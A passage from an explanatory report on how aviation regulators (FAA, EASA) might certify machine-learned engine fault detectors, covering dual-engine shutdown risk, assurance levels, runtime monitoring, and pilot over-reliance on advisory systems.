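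Losing both engines could be catastrophic. Both detectors would use the same model, so heavy rain or volcanic ash might cause errors in both at once. Suppose the detectors just met the limit for single shutdowns, but one in every 1,000 false shutdowns affected both engines. Both engines would then shut down together once in 100 million hours, ten times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

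A simple hand-written rule could block the second shutdown, but it could also stop the detector from shutting down an engine that was really on fire. The FAA plans research into a related idea, in which conventional software monitors a learned system and limits its output or switches to a backup. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that a developer cannot claim a lower assurance level for a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. If the shutdown function needed one of the two highest levels, EASA would not initially accept a learned detector for it.

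An engineer might get approval sooner by writing a narrow rule for a known fault, as Rolls-Royce did after the Qantas accident. Such a rule would detect fewer kinds of fault, but engineers could trace each condition to a physical cause.

### Do advisory tools need this much evidence?

Some people in the industry think regulators should pay less attention to how software works. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes one as saying, "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance." In this view, developers should verify what a function does and how it affects safety, whether it uses a neural network or conventional code.

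The argument is strongest for a detector that only adds information. Suppose a learned model detects more faults with fewer false alarms than a fixed temperature limit an engineer chose from experience, when both are tested on the same recordings. The model would still require far more documentation. Pilots would keep their certified alerts if it failed, while a long approval process would delay any benefit. The FAA acknowledges that excessive demands on low-risk systems could prevent the industry from gaining the experience it needs.

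According to mefby, EASA's latest draft would let a system shown to improve overall safety qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The draft would also let developers gather evidence by running a system during real operations without using its output.

A system that only gives advice can still affect safety, because people act on that advice. EASA warns that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Pilots may also treat the absence of a warning as advice. A diagnostic display that reported no engine fault would have strengthened the AirAsia X crew's mistaken doubts about their oil pressure warning, even though it recommended nothing.

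Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems whose reasoning nobody can follow ("black box" systems) unsuitable where people must be able to examine how an output arose. The association also argues that labelling a system "AI" does not justify less control or understanding.

This reply is weak for maintenance alerts that only prompt extra inspections, and such alerts need little evidence under either regulator's approach. It is much stronger for crew advice, because a pilot may have only seconds to decide and no way to look inside the engine. Running the detector on real flights with its output hidden from pilots would measure its false alarms but not how pilots respond to them.
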